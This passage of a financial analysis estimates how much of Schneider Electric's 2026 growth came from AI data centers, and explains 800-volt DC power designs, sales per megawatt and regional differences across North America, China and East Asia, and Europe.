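A customer can pay extra for equipment that lets it open sooner and still save money. Donen and Pfeiffer estimate that electrical and power equipment makes up 5% to 15% of the cost of building a data center, while a delay can leave the entire site idle. If financing costs the owner 10% a year, a one-month delay costs about 0.8% of the price of the site, or 6% to 17% of the bill for electrical equipment, before counting lost income from the computers. So an owner could pay around a tenth more for the electrical equipment to open a month earlier and roughly break even on financing costs alone.

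Prefabrication saves time only if the factory can deliver, and the company has been adding capacity. On the July call, Blum described an agreement with Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, to produce more prefabricated modules in North America. Using a partner's factories also limits the damage to Schneider Electric if orders slow. In France, the company has committed to building a prefabrication plant near the data centers that the Japanese investor SoftBank is planning, once work on those data centers begins. Some customers have gone beyond ordering equipment. Switch, a data center operator, has a $1.9 billion "supply capacity agreement" with the company.

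Supplying integrated systems is harder than selling cabinets because the supplier becomes responsible for how everything works together. Alasdair Leslie of Bernstein told Blum that a close competitor had just said it was on a learning curve with more integrated systems, and asked whether Schneider Electric might have the same trouble. Blum said the company had more than 20 years of experience in data centers and chose customers that offered a long-term relationship and a good return. But he said this wasn't easy given the rate of growth, and that problems were always possible.

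Many of these projects include software and field services. ETAP, which Schneider Electric owns, makes software that simulates an electrical system before anyone builds it. Schneider Electric said installation and start-up work led the growth of Energy Management's field services in the second quarter of 2026.

### Why 54 volts isn't enough

The 54-volt busbar works well in a rack that uses tens of kilowatts, but it becomes impractical at a megawatt. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so a 1-megawatt rack draws about 18,500 amperes at 54 volts, compared with 1,250 at 800 volts.

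A conductor loses power as heat equal to its resistance multiplied by the square of the current. A busbar with a resistance of 10 millionths of an ohm loses about 3,400 watts at 18,500 amperes. Cutting the current by a factor of about 15, to 1,250 amperes, cuts the loss by a factor of about 220, to about 16 watts.

In practice, the 54-volt bar would have to be much thicker than the 800-volt bar, so most of the benefit of a higher voltage is that the rack needs less copper. If each square millimeter of copper carries the same current in both designs, the 800-volt bar needs about one fifteenth as much copper and gives off about one fifteenth as much heat.

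The gain is much smaller outside the rack, because power already travels through the building at a higher voltage, often as 480-volt three-phase AC in the United States. Delivering a megawatt this way takes about 1,200 amperes in each of three conductors, while 800-volt DC takes 1,250 amperes in each of two. DC therefore needs about a third less copper, which is useful but not enough to justify redesigning a building.

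There are two better reasons to make the change outside the rack as well. Power supplies take up room in the rack that could hold processors, and each conversion between AC and DC, or from one voltage to another, wastes some energy. If every conversion loses 2%, a chain of four delivers 92% of the power and a chain of two delivers 96%. For 100 megawatts of computers, the shorter chain would draw about 4 megawatts less from the grid.

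AI servers also cause sudden changes in power demand. MoveTheNeedle.news' *SolarEdge develops 800 VDC power for AI data centres* (2026) explains that large groups of graphics processors can raise or lower their power use together. Batteries or capacitors near the racks can absorb some of these swings before they reach the rest of the building, and they are simpler to connect to a DC supply than to an AC one.

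### Schneider Electric's plans for 800 volts

Schneider Electric's first step is a "sidecar", a cabinet that stands beside the computer rack, converts the building's AC into 800-volt DC and stores some energy. The company is developing one with Nvidia for racks of up to 1.2 megawatts. The sidecar is a practical intermediate stage because most of the building can stay as it is.

The later step changes the building by replacing conventional transformers with solid-state ones. A conventional transformer uses coils of wire around a metal core to turn one AC voltage into another. A solid-state transformer uses fast electronic switches and can turn medium-voltage AC into 800-volt DC in one unit. Facilities Dive (2026) reported that Schneider Electric had designed an 800-volt data center with solid-state transformers as part of its work with Nvidia.

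In July 2026, Blum said that the company was testing a prototype with a couple of customers and aimed to have a fully industrialized version within two years. He said that the change would take time and that not everything would switch to the new design. At the end of November, 800-volt DC was still at the planning stage in Japan, where Schneider Electric held a briefing on the problems of installing it, according to クラウド Watch's *将来の800V DC実装に向けてデータセンター業界が今しておくべきこととは* (2026). Very little of the record third-quarter revenue can have come from this equipment.

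Safety is one of those problems. When a circuit breaker opens, current can keep flowing through the air as a very hot electric arc. AC drops to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which gives the arc a chance to go out. DC doesn't, so the breaker has to force the arc out or stop the current electronically. In August 2026, Schneider Electric published a study that used ETAP's software to simulate faults in two typical 800-volt designs, according to Eco News' *Schneider Electric releases pioneering study assessing arc flash risk in 800 VDC* (2026). Simulations can help engineers choose the right protection, but engineers will also need experience from working sites.

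#### Which products could lose sales?

The sidecar replaces little of the equipment Schneider Electric sells, but solid-state transformers could replace much of it. The table shows what would probably happen to each kind of equipment if a site used only one of the two designs.

| Existing equipment | With a sidecar | With solid-state transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-voltage switchgear | Still needed | Still needed |
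| Conventional transformers | Still needed | Mostly replaced |
| Low-voltage AC switchboards | Still needed | Needed only for lights, pumps and other AC equipment |
| Central AC UPS | Could be smaller, or unnecessary at some sites | Replaced by batteries on the DC side |
| AC busways and distribution units | Needed as far as the sidecar | Replaced by DC versions |
| AC power supplies in the rack | Moved into the sidecar | Unnecessary |
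| Liquid cooling | Still needed | Still needed |

The UPS is the product to watch because Schneider Electric leads that market and UPS sales were one of the main sources of its data center growth in the second quarter. A competing 800-volt power rack, which Vertiv introduced in May 2026, shows how the sidecar could reduce the need for a UPS. The rack has 30 modules of 30 kilowatts each, or 900 kilowatts in all. Its batteries last at least 50 seconds, according to ServerNews' *Vertiv дополнила серию решений для электропитания 800 В DC* (2026). That could be long enough for a generator to start, but if the generator fails to start, it leaves much less time to respond than a UPS with 5 to 10 minutes of battery power.

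Schneider Electric would also have new products to sell, including solid-state transformers, DC switchgear, DC busways and batteries. It has relevant experience outside data centers. In November 2026, its *Energy intelligence in action* (2026) announced a preview of DC switchgear for the power grid and new low-voltage DC equipment for battery storage.

The greater danger is probably that a new design gives customers a reason to consider new suppliers. SolarEdge, which makes electronics for solar panels, already has part of a solid-state transformer working in its laboratory and reports an efficiency above 99% for that part. Companies like this have little chance of taking over the market for conventional switchgear, but they know a lot about converting and controlling DC. Schneider Electric already supplies these customers and can combine the new equipment with switchgear, cooling and service,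 which should help it keep much of the business. Its lead in UPS wouldn't automatically carry over, though.

### How much could Schneider Electric sell per megawatt?

Sales per megawatt depend heavily on how much of a site's equipment Schneider Electric supplies. The estimates here are calculated from Donen and Pfeiffer's figures for the United States, and none come from the company.

Donen and Pfeiffer expect US data center capacity to grow by 60 gigawatts by 2030, creating a market of more than $100 billion for suppliers of electrical and power equipment. That is about $1.7 million per megawatt, split among all suppliers.

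Schneider Electric's share is harder to estimate. The three largest UPS makers have about 70% of the market, so the leader must have at least 23%. The three largest makers of power distribution units have about half of that market, an average of 17% each. If Schneider Electric supplied a quarter of all the electrical equipment, its sales would be about $0.4 million per megawatt. That figure could be somewhat lower, because the $100 billion may include generators, which the company doesn't sell.

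An estimate based on Schneider's actual sales is similar. Donen and Pfeiffer put its data center revenue at about $9.5 billion a year in October 2025, and say that every electrical supplier they cover earns at least half of its data center revenue in the United States. For Schneider, that would be at least $4.75 billion a year. If the 60 gigawatts arrive evenly over five years, or 12 gigawatts a year, that comes to about $0.4 million per megawatt.

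This second method has errors in both directions. The $4.75 billion includes cooling, and probably services and replacements for older sites, so the estimate for new electrical equipment is too high. But 12 gigawatts is an average for the years to 2030, and if builders added less than that in 2025, the estimate is too low.

An average includes many sites where Schneider Electric sells little or nothing. At a site where it supplied nearly all the electrical equipment, its sales could approach $1.7 million per megawatt.

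| | Per megawatt | 100-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Schneider Electric with a quarter of the electrical equipment | About $0.4 million | About $40 million |
| Schneider Electric with nearly all the electrical equipment | Up to about $1.7 million | Up to about $170 million |
| All suppliers, all equipment except computers | About $3.7 million to $4.2 million | About $370 million to $420 million |

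The last row uses Donen and Pfeiffer's estimate that power systems account for 40% to 45% of spending on data center equipment other than computers. No single supplier could win all of that spending, but the row shows how much more a supplier could sell to a customer that also buys cooling. A large cooling order could take Schneider Electric's total above $170 million.

At about $1.15 to the euro, the rate in late July 2026, $40 million to $170 million is roughly €35 million to €150 million. Even the top of that range is about 1.3% of Schneider Electric's third-quarter revenue, and the company would normally receive it over several quarters. Many sites of this size, or a few much larger ones, are needed to clearly affect the company's growth.

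Schneider Electric's sales per megawatt may also rise. Donen and Pfeiffer report that Eaton estimates its own sales per megawatt could double as data centers become more complex. Liquid cooling and prefabricated modules could bring Schneider Electric a similar increase. The effect of 800-volt equipment is less certain because some of its sales would replace sales of older equipment.

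## How much of the growth came from data centers?

Data centers probably accounted for between half and two thirds of Schneider Electric's organic growth in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly €0.8 billion to €1.1 billion of the €1.66 billion total. This is an estimate because the company describes its data center business in words and percentages rather than euros.

As reported in KSL's *Schneider Electric raises 2026 targets again on booming data centre demand* (2026), Blum's statement on the third quarter gave triple-digit growth in data center demand but no revenue in euros or growth rate for sales. For the second quarter, Schneider Electric had said that demand in Data Center and Networks was up "triple-digit" and sales grew "strong double-digit", which means that orders at least doubled while sales grew by less than 100%.

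### Why orders can double when sales don't

Suppose a company takes €100 million of orders every quarter and delivers each order in equal parts over the next four quarters. Its revenue is also €100 million a quarter. Then orders jump to €200 million a quarter and stay there.

| Quarter | Orders | Revenue | Orders, change over a year | Revenue, change over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | €100 million | €100 million | 0% | 0% |
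| The jump | €200 million | €100 million | +100% | 0% |
| One quarter later | €200 million | €125 million | +100% | +25% |
| Two quarters later | €200 million | €150 million | +100% | +50% |
| Three quarters later | €200 million | €175 million | +100% | +75% |
| Four quarters later | €200 million | €200 million | 0% | +100% |

Revenue does not double until the quarter when order growth falls back to zero. Real orders are less regular, and the company also needs enough factory capacity to fill them. Some recent orders are for much later delivery. Blum said these orders improved the company's view of its business in 2027 and 2028, according to ABC Bourse.

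Data center sales also can't have doubled. If data centers were a quarter of revenue a year earlier, a doubling would have added 25 percentage points to the company's growth. Total organic growth was 16.9%, so sales to other customers would have had to fall by about 11%. But sales grew in all end-markets, according to Quartr.

### How large is the data center business?

Published estimates of the data center share range from about 20% to 30%, partly because they measure different things.

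In October 2025, BNN Bloomberg's *Schneider Electric beats organic growth forecast as AI boom fuels data centre demand* gave a forecast that data centers would make up more than 24% of Schneider's revenue in the coming year. That figure probably included networks, since the company reports the two together. Reuters reported in February 2026 that data centers and networks made up 30% of orders, not revenue. Blum's rough description of the end-markets that month put the two near 28% of revenue, after scaling the shares to add up to 100%. Donen and Pfeiffer gave the lowest figure, an estimate of $9.5 billion a year, which was worth about €8.2 billion in October 2025, or a fifth of that year's revenue.

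The growth in the backlog can reconcile data centers' share of orders with their share of revenue. Schneider Electric took roughly €44 billion of orders in 2025, and data centers' 30% share was about €13.2 billion. The backlog grew by €3.9 billion over the year. If data centers accounted for all of that increase, their revenue was €9.3 billion, or 23% of the company's total. If they accounted for 30% of it, their share of revenue was also 30%. The true share should be between 23% and 30%, probably in the lower half of that range, because data center orders were growing much faster than other orders. A share of about 25% fits this calculation and most of the published figures.

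The end-market also includes power equipment for smaller systems (Distributed IT). Sales of this equipment grew by only a low single-digit percentage in the second quarter, so sales to data centers themselves grew faster than the end-market as a whole. For example, if Distributed IT were a fifth of the end-market and grew by 2%, sales to data centers would have to grow by almost 50% for the whole end-market to grow by 40%.

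### From share to contribution

Total growth is an average of growth in data centers and growth in everything else, weighted by their shares of revenue a year earlier. Rearranging this gives:

growth of the rest = (total growth − share × data center growth) ÷ (1 − share)

If data centers made up 30% of the business and grew by 40%, they contributed 12 of the 16.9 percentage points of growth. The other 70% of the business contributed the remaining 4.9 points, so it grew by 7%. The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

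| Data center growth | 20% share | 25% share | 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.0 points; rest +13.6% | 7.5 points; rest +12.5% | 9.0 points; rest +11.3% |
| 40% | 8.0 points; rest +11.1% | 10.0 points; rest +9.2% | 12.0 points; rest +7.0% |
| 50% | 10.0 points; rest +8.6% | 12.5 points; rest +5.9% | 15.0 points; rest +2.7% |
| 60% | 12.0 points; rest +6.1% | 15.0 points; rest +2.5% | 18.0 points; rest −1.6% |

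Some of these combinations are unlikely. Industrial Automation, which sells little to data centers, grew by 8.1% and contributed about 1.4 points to the company's growth. If data centers had a 30% share of sales and grew by 50%, Energy Management's sales to buildings, industry and infrastructure would have barely grown. If data centers grew by 60% at the same share, those other sales would have fallen.

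"Strong double-digit" growth could mean less than 40%. The half-year release uses the same phrase for Energy Management in the United States, and Energy Management grew by 24.8% across North America.

#### A check from the second quarter

The second-quarter figures help narrow the range because Schneider Electric broke them down by region and said which customers drove the growth. Energy Management in North America added about €830 million of organic revenue, about half of the company's total increase of €1,640 million or so. In the United States, its sales to industry and infrastructure fell overall, while sales to buildings grew. Data centers also drove the growth in Canada, and sales in Mexico declined. If other customers added a net €100 million, data centers in North America contributed a little over €700 million.

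Energy Management in China and East Asia added another €260 million. Data centers led that growth, but chip plants and other customers also contributed, so an estimate of €100 million to €200 million for data centers seems reasonable. Data center sales fell in Europe and rose in Australia, and these changes may roughly cancel out. That would bring the total from data centers to about €800 million to €1 billion, or 8 to 10 of the 16.5 percentage points of growth in the second quarter. Since data centers made up a quarter of last year's revenue, their sales would have grown by about 32% to 40%.

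Total growth was almost the same in the third quarter, so the data center contribution was probably similar. A range of 8 to 11 points allows for a slightly larger contribution, which could have come from more of the year's orders being delivered. The example with a 30% share and 40% growth is just above this range. It is possible, but it combines the highest share with fairly fast growth.

### What the split by type of sale adds

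Schneider Electric publishes growth rates for Products, Systems, and Software and Services. Multiplying each category's rate by its share of revenue a year earlier, which Quartr gives in its summary for the third quarter of 2025, shows how much that category contributed to the 16.9% growth.

| Type of sale | Share, third quarter of 2025 | Organic growth, third quarter of 2026 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
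| Products | 48% | +17% | 8.2 points |
| Systems | 34% | +22% | 7.5 points |
| Software and Services | 18% | +7% | 1.3 points |

The contributions add up to 17.0 because of rounding. Products contributed slightly more than Systems. This is perhaps surprising in a data center boom, since prefabricated power rooms and large cooling orders count as Systems.

Systems sales are an imprecise measure of data center sales. A data center also needs thousands of catalogue circuit breakers, which count as Products, and technicians to install equipment and start it up. Infrastructure and buildings customers also made good contributions to the growth of Energy Management's Systems sales in the second quarter.

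The split still helps test the estimates. Even if data centers had supplied all of the growth in Systems, they would have contributed only 7.5 points. To reach 12 points, they would also have had to supply nearly half of the combined growth in Products, Software and Services. Part of that growth came from Industrial Automation's sales and higher catalogue prices, so 12 points looks a little high on this evidence too.

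Schneider Electric (2025) reported that Products grew only 3% in the third quarter of 2025, when the company as a whole grew 9.0%. A year later, Products grew 17%. That improvement accounts for almost 7 of the 8 points by which the company's growth rate rose.

Systems had been growing quickly for longer. Schneider Electric (2026) reported that they grew 19% in the last quarter of 2025, with data centers the most notable source. Growth was 16% in the first quarter of 2026, 28% in the second and 22% in the third. Data center projects therefore explain much of the company's already strong growth in 2025, but not most of the acceleration since then. Some of that acceleration could come from data centers buying more catalogue products, and some comes from price increases.

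### How much was price?

Higher product prices added €280 million to first-half revenue. Based on the ratio Fast gave in July, about €80 million of that came in the first quarter and €200 million in the second, so price contributed about 2 of the company's 16.5 percentage points of growth in the second quarter.

Schneider Electric raised prices further during the second quarter, but its third-quarter figures don't separate price from volume in the same way. If higher prices added between €200 million and €300 million, they contributed 2 to 3 of the 16.9 percentage points of growth.

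Nearly half of the company's revenue comes from Products, so the price effect there was about twice as large as for the whole company. The first-quarter growth rate comes from Schneider Electric (2026), and the price effects are estimates based on the amounts above.

| Quarter of 2026 | Growth of Products | From price | From volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9% | About 2 points | About 7 points |
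| Second | 13% | About 4 points | About 9 points |
| Third, if price added €200 million to €300 million | 17% | 4 to 6 points | 11 to 13 points |

Volume growth probably sped up in both quarters. Price increases would have had to add about €380 million in the third quarter, nearly twice the second quarter's amount, for Products' volume growth to stay at 9%.

The €280 million covers only Products. Schneider Electric may also have charged more for its engineered projects, which would add to the growth in Systems but not to this figure. The volume estimates for the whole company are therefore upper limits.

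Price increases made growth outside data centers look somewhat stronger than it was. Customers outside data centers buy most of the catalogue products, so they probably paid most of the price increase. If they paid three quarters of the €250 million, that would account for about 2.5 percentage points of the growth in sales to them. Where the table of shares and growth rates shows those sales growing by 9.2%, for instance, their volume would have grown by less than 7%.

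### Buildings, industry and infrastructure

Blum said that third-quarter demand "remained healthy across all four end-markets". The half-year release has more detail about the three besides data centers. It covers April to June, but overall conditions are unlikely to have changed much in one quarter.

Demand from buildings was strong for a second straight quarter. It was strongest in hospitals, public buildings and commercial real estate, and non-residential sales in Europe led revenue growth. Housing was more mixed, with strength in India and improvement in Europe, but interest rates and economic uncertainty held back sales in the United States and China. India's residential growth included home backup power and storage, which have little to do with AI.

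In Industry, equipment orders for semiconductor plants at least doubled, growing most strongly in China and East Asia and in North America. These plants need reliable electricity as well as controls, so both of Schneider Electric's businesses sell to them. Demand from machine builders and makers of individual goods continued to recover, led by India and the United States. Sales to process industries, such as chemicals and mining, grew again after slipping in the first quarter.

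Power grids and transportation led Infrastructure. Utilities were connecting renewable power and expanding local distribution networks, and some were buying switchgear without SF₆. Demand from water companies fell slightly from a strong quarter a year earlier.

### Was the growth broad?

The company's description of its growth as "broad-based" is fair if it means that most kinds of customers bought more. If data centers contributed 8 to 11 percentage points of the growth, other customers contributed 6 to 9. Even if sales to data centers had not grown from a year earlier, Schneider Electric could still have grown at around the 7% to 10% rate it had targeted in February for 2026.

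Europe is the clearest evidence for this view. Energy Management grew by 7.8% there in the second quarter even though its data center sales declined, so its sales to other customers must have grown by more than 7.8%.

In the United States, Energy Management would have grown only slightly in the second quarter without data centers, because its sales to industry and infrastructure fell and housing was weak. Across the whole company, data centers made up about a quarter of the business but produced at least half of the growth.

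Some of Schneider Electric's sales outside the Data Center and Networks end-market also depend on data centers. Some of the new semiconductor plants will make processors and memory for AI, and chip makers would have less reason to expand if data center construction slowed. A utility that strengthens its network to connect a data center counts as an infrastructure customer. Schneider Electric doesn't publish the size of these indirect sales, but a fall in AI investment would hurt them too.

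Sales to hospitals, Indian homes and European utilities have causes other than data centers, and there are enough of these sales to support the claim of broad growth. Faster growth in Products also supports the claim, but less strongly, because higher prices and data centers each account for part of the acceleration.

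## Why is North America the largest market, and why did China and East Asia grow faster?

North America is Schneider Electric's largest market because the company had a big electrical business there before the AI boom, and because the cloud companies that build the most data centers are American. China and East Asia grew faster in the third quarter of 2026 because data center sales there rose quickly from a much smaller base.

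North America was still the largest source of Energy Management revenue in the third quarter, according to DiGangi, but China and East Asia had higher organic growth both in the quarter and over the first nine months. In the second quarter, North America had the higher organic growth. The table gives Energy Management's figures for the first half, with first-quarter growth calculated from the other columns.

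| Region | Revenue, second quarter | Organic growth, first quarter | Organic growth, second quarter | Revenue, first half | Organic growth, first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | €4,174 million | About 16% | 24.8% | €7,545 million | 20.7% |
| Europe | €2,178 million | About 9% | 7.8% | €4,188 million | 8.4% |
| China and East Asia | €1,565 million | About 17.5% | 19.7% | €2,865 million | 18.7% |
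| South Asia and International | €1,677 million | About 7% | 13.2% | €3,043 million | 10.4% |
| Total | €9,594 million | 12.8% | 17.7% | €17,641 million | 15.4% |

China and East Asia also grew slightly faster than North America in the first quarter. Its lead in the third looks like a reversal mainly because North America's growth jumped unusually in the second.

### How much faster did China and East Asia grow?

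Sales growth in China and East Asia was two percentage points behind North America's after six months but ahead after nine. The third quarter accounts for only a little over a third of nine-month sales, so the region must have outgrown North America by about four points or more in that quarter.

Energy Management grew by 18.8%, or about €1,520 million. If Europe and South Asia and International together grew by 10%, as they did in the second quarter, they would have added about €350 million, leaving €1,170 million for the other two regions. The next table shows some ways to divide that amount. These are estimates, not the company's regional figures, and they assume that each region had the same share of Energy Management's sales in the third quarter of 2025 as in the second.

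| If China and East Asia grew by | It added | North America added | North America grew by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | €360 million | €810 million | 24% |
| 32% | €420 million | €750 million | 23% |
| 36% | €470 million | €700 million | 21% |
| 45% | €580 million | €590 million | 18% |

The gap in the first row is close to the four-point minimum. If Europe and South Asia and International grew by 14% instead of 10%, North America's growth would be about four points lower in every row.

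Growth in China and East Asia almost certainly sped up. If it had stayed at 19.7%, North America could have grown by at most 16%, and the other two regions would have needed combined growth of more than 21%. But KSL reported that China and East Asia led the quarter's growth, so the other two regions' combined growth can't have been higher than theirs.

North American growth probably slowed a little, perhaps to the low twenties in percentage terms. Orders from American hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centers for their own cloud and AI services, were still strong. China and East Asia seem to have overtaken North America's growth rate mostly because their own growth accelerated.

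### Why the faster region added less money

In published figures, North America's Energy Management sales rose by about €720 million in the second quarter, and those in China and East Asia rose by about €260 million. North America's sales were more than two and a half times as large a year earlier, so China and East Asia would have had to grow more than two and a half times as fast to add the same amount.

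The same was very likely true in the third quarter. On the estimates above, China and East Asia would have had to grow about 45% to match North America's contribution. If they grew 28% to 36%, North America still added 1.5 to 2.25 times as much.

A small base also makes growth less steady. An extra €100 million of deliveries in one quarter adds about eight percentage points to Energy Management's growth in China and East Asia, but only three in North America. One 100-megawatt data center could bring in that much if Schneider Electric supplied most of the electrical equipment. Finishing a few projects in September instead of October can therefore change which region grows faster, so one quarter's lead is weak evidence of a lasting change.

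Measured in euros, China and East Asia were already growing nearly as fast as North America in the second quarter. The weaker dollar cut North America's growth from 24.8% on an organic basis to 21.0% as reported, while China and East Asia grew 19.7% on both measures.

### What makes North America so large?

Schneider Electric's American business long predates the demand for AI. Quartr lists Square D, an American maker of circuit breakers and switchboards, among the company's earlier acquisitions. Schneider Electric therefore already had products that met American standards and were familiar to distributors and electricians when data center orders rose sharply.

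North America's lead comes entirely from Energy Management. In the second quarter, the region produced 44% of that business's revenue but only 22% of Industrial Automation's, less than either Europe or China and East Asia. Energy Management sales were more than ten times Industrial Automation sales in North America, compared with about three times in China and East Asia.

Hyperscalers and large colocation operators led US growth in the second quarter, buying prefabricated power rooms, cooling equipment and UPS systems. In October 2025, Hilary Maxson, then chief financial officer, was already describing "strong and accelerating demand from new AI-related players". The trade publication Utility Dive reported her comment along with 17% growth in North American Energy Management for the third quarter of 2025.

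North America grew by 15% organically across both businesses in 2025, which makes its further growth in 2026 more impressive.

Data center customers have also begun to increase Industrial Automation's sales in the United States, which grew by a mid-single-digit percentage in the second quarter. Makers of machines and individual goods contributed to the growth, some of which came through online sales. Chemical, energy and paper companies bought more after a weak period.

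#### The weak parts of the region

Sales to data centers grew much faster than sales to most other customers in the United States. Energy Management's sales to industry and infrastructure fell overall, although semiconductor plants and energy and chemical companies bought more, and sales to power utilities were stable. Sales for commercial and public buildings grew solidly, but housing remained weak.

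The Canadian market resembled the US market on a smaller scale. Energy Management grew there by a double-digit percentage in the second quarter, mainly because of colocation operators and early investments in AI. Industrial Automation grew at a similar pace, led by energy, chemical and transportation customers.

Mexico was the weakest of the three countries. Its Energy Management sales fell by a mid-single-digit percentage, after sharp declines in earlier quarters. Schneider Electric attributed the weakness to economic and trade uncertainty that began in the second quarter of 2025. Distributors had been running down their stocks, and when they stopped, their orders moved closer to what their customers were buying. The comparison with the previous year had also become easier. Industrial Automation sales in Mexico grew by a double-digit percentage, helped by sales of motor drives to consumer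 goods makers and water companies.

### How tariffs affect prices

A tariff is a tax on imports, so it raises the cost of equipment that Schneider Electric brings into the United States and of imported metal and parts for its American factories. The company has absorbed some of the cost, raised some prices and made more inside the country.

Without the refund it received, tariffs would have added about €200 million to the company's costs in the first half of 2026. If nearly all of that came from the United States, it equals about 2.5% of North American revenue. A price increase of a few percent would cover it, but customers whose contracts already set prices wouldn't pay more immediately.

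Schneider Electric had already raised North American prices in 2025. In the third quarter of that year, falling prices in China offset the increase, so the 3% growth in catalogue products came from volume, according to the company's *Troisième trimestre 2025* (2025). Schneider Electric (2026) reported that price and volume contributed about equally to growth of 4% in the fourth quarter, with North America leading the price rises and prices in China still falling.

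Organic growth includes price changes, so regional price differences make North America look somewhat stronger than it was and China somewhat weaker. Higher catalogue prices added an estimated €200 million to worldwide revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If half of that came from North America, it accounted for under three of the region's 23.1 points of growth across both businesses. Even if all of it did, it accounted for only about five points, so on any reasonable assumption the region's growth came mostly from volume.

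In China, by contrast, adjusting for price changes raises the growth figure. If prices there were still falling by 2% a year and sales grew by 20%, the company would have sold about 22% more equipment.

### Why Schneider Electric is building more in the United States

As of October 2025, Schneider Electric planned to invest more than $700 million in its US expansion through 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Schneider Electric beats organic growth forecast as AI boom fuels data centre* (2025). The company can easily afford this, since it is about €620 million, or less than 4% of one year's North American revenue at the pace of early 2026.

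Tariffs are one reason to build factories in North America, but probably not the main one. North American Energy Management revenue rose by a fifth in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, and the company would have needed more capacity to support that growth even without tariffs. Large items such as switchboards and prefabricated power rooms are also expensive to ship across an ocean, and a nearby factory can respond faster when a customer changes a design.

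Local production also reduces currency risk. When the dollar weakens, American sales are worth less in euros, but the wages and materials the company pays for in dollars also cost less in euros. A factory in France that exports to Texas doesn't have that protection, because its costs stay in euros while its revenue falls.

Local production doesn't remove the effect of tariffs completely. An American factory may still use imported copper, steel or electronic parts, and American suppliers can raise their own prices when tariffs make foreign competitors more expensive. Making 90% of what it sells in a region within that region, as Schneider aims to do, should therefore reduce its tariff bill by less than 90%. The agreement with Foxconn to produce more prefabricated modules in North America serves the same aim.

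### What drove growth in China and East Asia?

Data centers were the main source of the region's growth in the third quarter. KSL reported that Schneider Electric sold directly to large customers in social media, technology and digital infrastructure, and to domestic and regional colocation operators. In the second quarter, the company had described its large Chinese customers as social media, e-commerce and technology companies.

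An internet company that builds its own data center buys the electrical equipment, much as an American hyperscaler does. If it rents space instead, the colocation operator buys the equipment and the internet company pays for it over time through the rent. A supplier that sells to both groups loses less business when customers switch from building to renting.

Much of the growth was outside China. In the second quarter, Indonesia and Malaysia led Energy Management growth in the rest of the region as work on data center projects advanced. Such projects also drove growth in Thailand and Japan, while Singapore grew strongly across several kinds of customers. The company records revenue from large projects as it completes and delivers them, so a country can grow quickly for a few quarters and then slow sharply when its projects finish. The region's third-quarter pace therefore may not continue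 into 2027.

#### Chip plants, machines and renewable power

Energy Management's sales to Chinese industry also grew strongly in the second quarter, led by semiconductor plants. Even a short power cut at such a plant can ruin chips that take weeks to make. In infrastructure, renewable power producers bought more equipment, including products for direct current. Solar panels and batteries work on direct current, so this demand is separate from the 800-volt designs for AI data centers.

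Industrial Automation also contributed, growing 19.6% organically in China and East Asia, more than twice as fast as in any other region. It supplied about €80 million of the region's €340 million increase across both businesses. In China, packaging and material-handling machines led the recovery, along with customers that sell abroad. Semiconductor equipment helped in Japan, and a transportation customer in Korea renewed its contract with AVEVA.

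China's building market remained weak, especially in housing. Schneider Electric now has relatively little exposure to housing there, so the weakness affects its growth in the country less than it once would have.

#### An easy comparison

Schneider Electric's sales across both its businesses grew by 15% in North America in the third quarter of 2025 but by only a low-single-digit percentage in China, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Revenues* (2025). Because growth in the third quarter of 2026 is measured against that weak quarter, the same increase in equipment sales produces a higher growth rate in China than it would have after a strong year.

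Growth over two years gives a rough idea of how much the regions' different growth in 2025 matters. North American Energy Management sales grew by 17% in the third quarter of 2025. If they then grew by 21% to 24%, they rose by about 42% to 45% over two years. If sales in China and East Asia grew by 3% and then by 28% to 36%, they rose by about 32% to 40%.

The 3% is a guess based on China's growth, and the result could change if East Asia did much better in 2025. But North America was probably still ahead over two years, even though it fell behind over one year.

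Weak sales in the third quarter of 2025 help explain why growth in China and East Asia was so high in the third quarter of 2026. They don't explain as well why growth accelerated from the second quarter, unless sales in the second quarter of 2025 were stronger. More data center deliveries better explain the acceleration.

### How do Chinese AI chips affect sales?

Huawei's best AI chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's, so a Chinese data center that uses them needs more power for the same amount of computing. That extra power requires more switchgear and cooling, and Schneider Electric's sales depend mostly on how much power its customers need.

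Chip supply can also limit growth in China, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. But internet companies also build traditional cloud data centers, which don't need the most advanced AI chips.

If Chinese customers could get more AI chips, they would probably build more data centers and buy more equipment from Schneider Electric. In parts of Europe, electricity is harder to get than chips.

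### What happened in Europe?

Europe's data center sales fell in the second quarter of 2026 from a high base a year earlier, when several countries had completed large projects. Data center projects still helped the Netherlands and Central and Eastern Europe lead growth among the region's smaller markets.

Sales to other customers more than made up for the fall. If data centers accounted for 15% of European Energy Management sales and fell by 10%, for example, other sales would have had to grow by about 11% to produce the region's 7.8% growth. Sales grew by a double-digit percentage in Italy and a high-single-digit percentage in Germany, with strong infrastructure sales in both. They grew by mid-single-digit percentages in France, Britain and Spain, helped by commercial and public buildings and power grids.

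Europe's total sales grew again in the third quarter, as did those of every other region. This doesn't show whether its data center sales recovered, because they had fallen in the second quarter even as the total rose. Orders were encouraging, though, with strong data center demand in all four regions in the second quarter, and Schneider Electric said the European market was still improving.

#### Why grid connections delay sales

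The developer of a large data center has to ask the grid operator for a connection, and the operator checks whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load. If they can't, the operator has to strengthen them first, which may involve new permits and land as well as new equipment.

A delay in getting power to a site can hold back Schneider Electric's revenue even after a customer has placed an order. The customer has little reason to accept switchboards and cooling units for a building that won't have power for another two years, so the order stays in the backlog and the revenue moves to a later quarter. If the developer builds in another country instead, Schneider may record the sale in a different region or lose it to a competitor.

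BNN Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that China and France were contributing strongly to data center sales, but that grid power availability was already a problem in other European countries. Grid delays probably explain part of Europe's slower data center growth over several years. The difficult comparison with the previous year better explains the fall in one quarter, since a long-standing shortage of connections would have affected both years.

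Schneider Electric also earns some money from solving the problem. Sales for power grids led the growth of its European Energy Management business in the second quarter, as utilities modernized their networks and added digital controls. These upgrades were for renewable energy and electrification generally, so only some of the sales relate to data centers. But a stronger network should let more data center projects go ahead, and the company can then sell equipment to both the utility and the data center.

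### India, Australia and the Middle East

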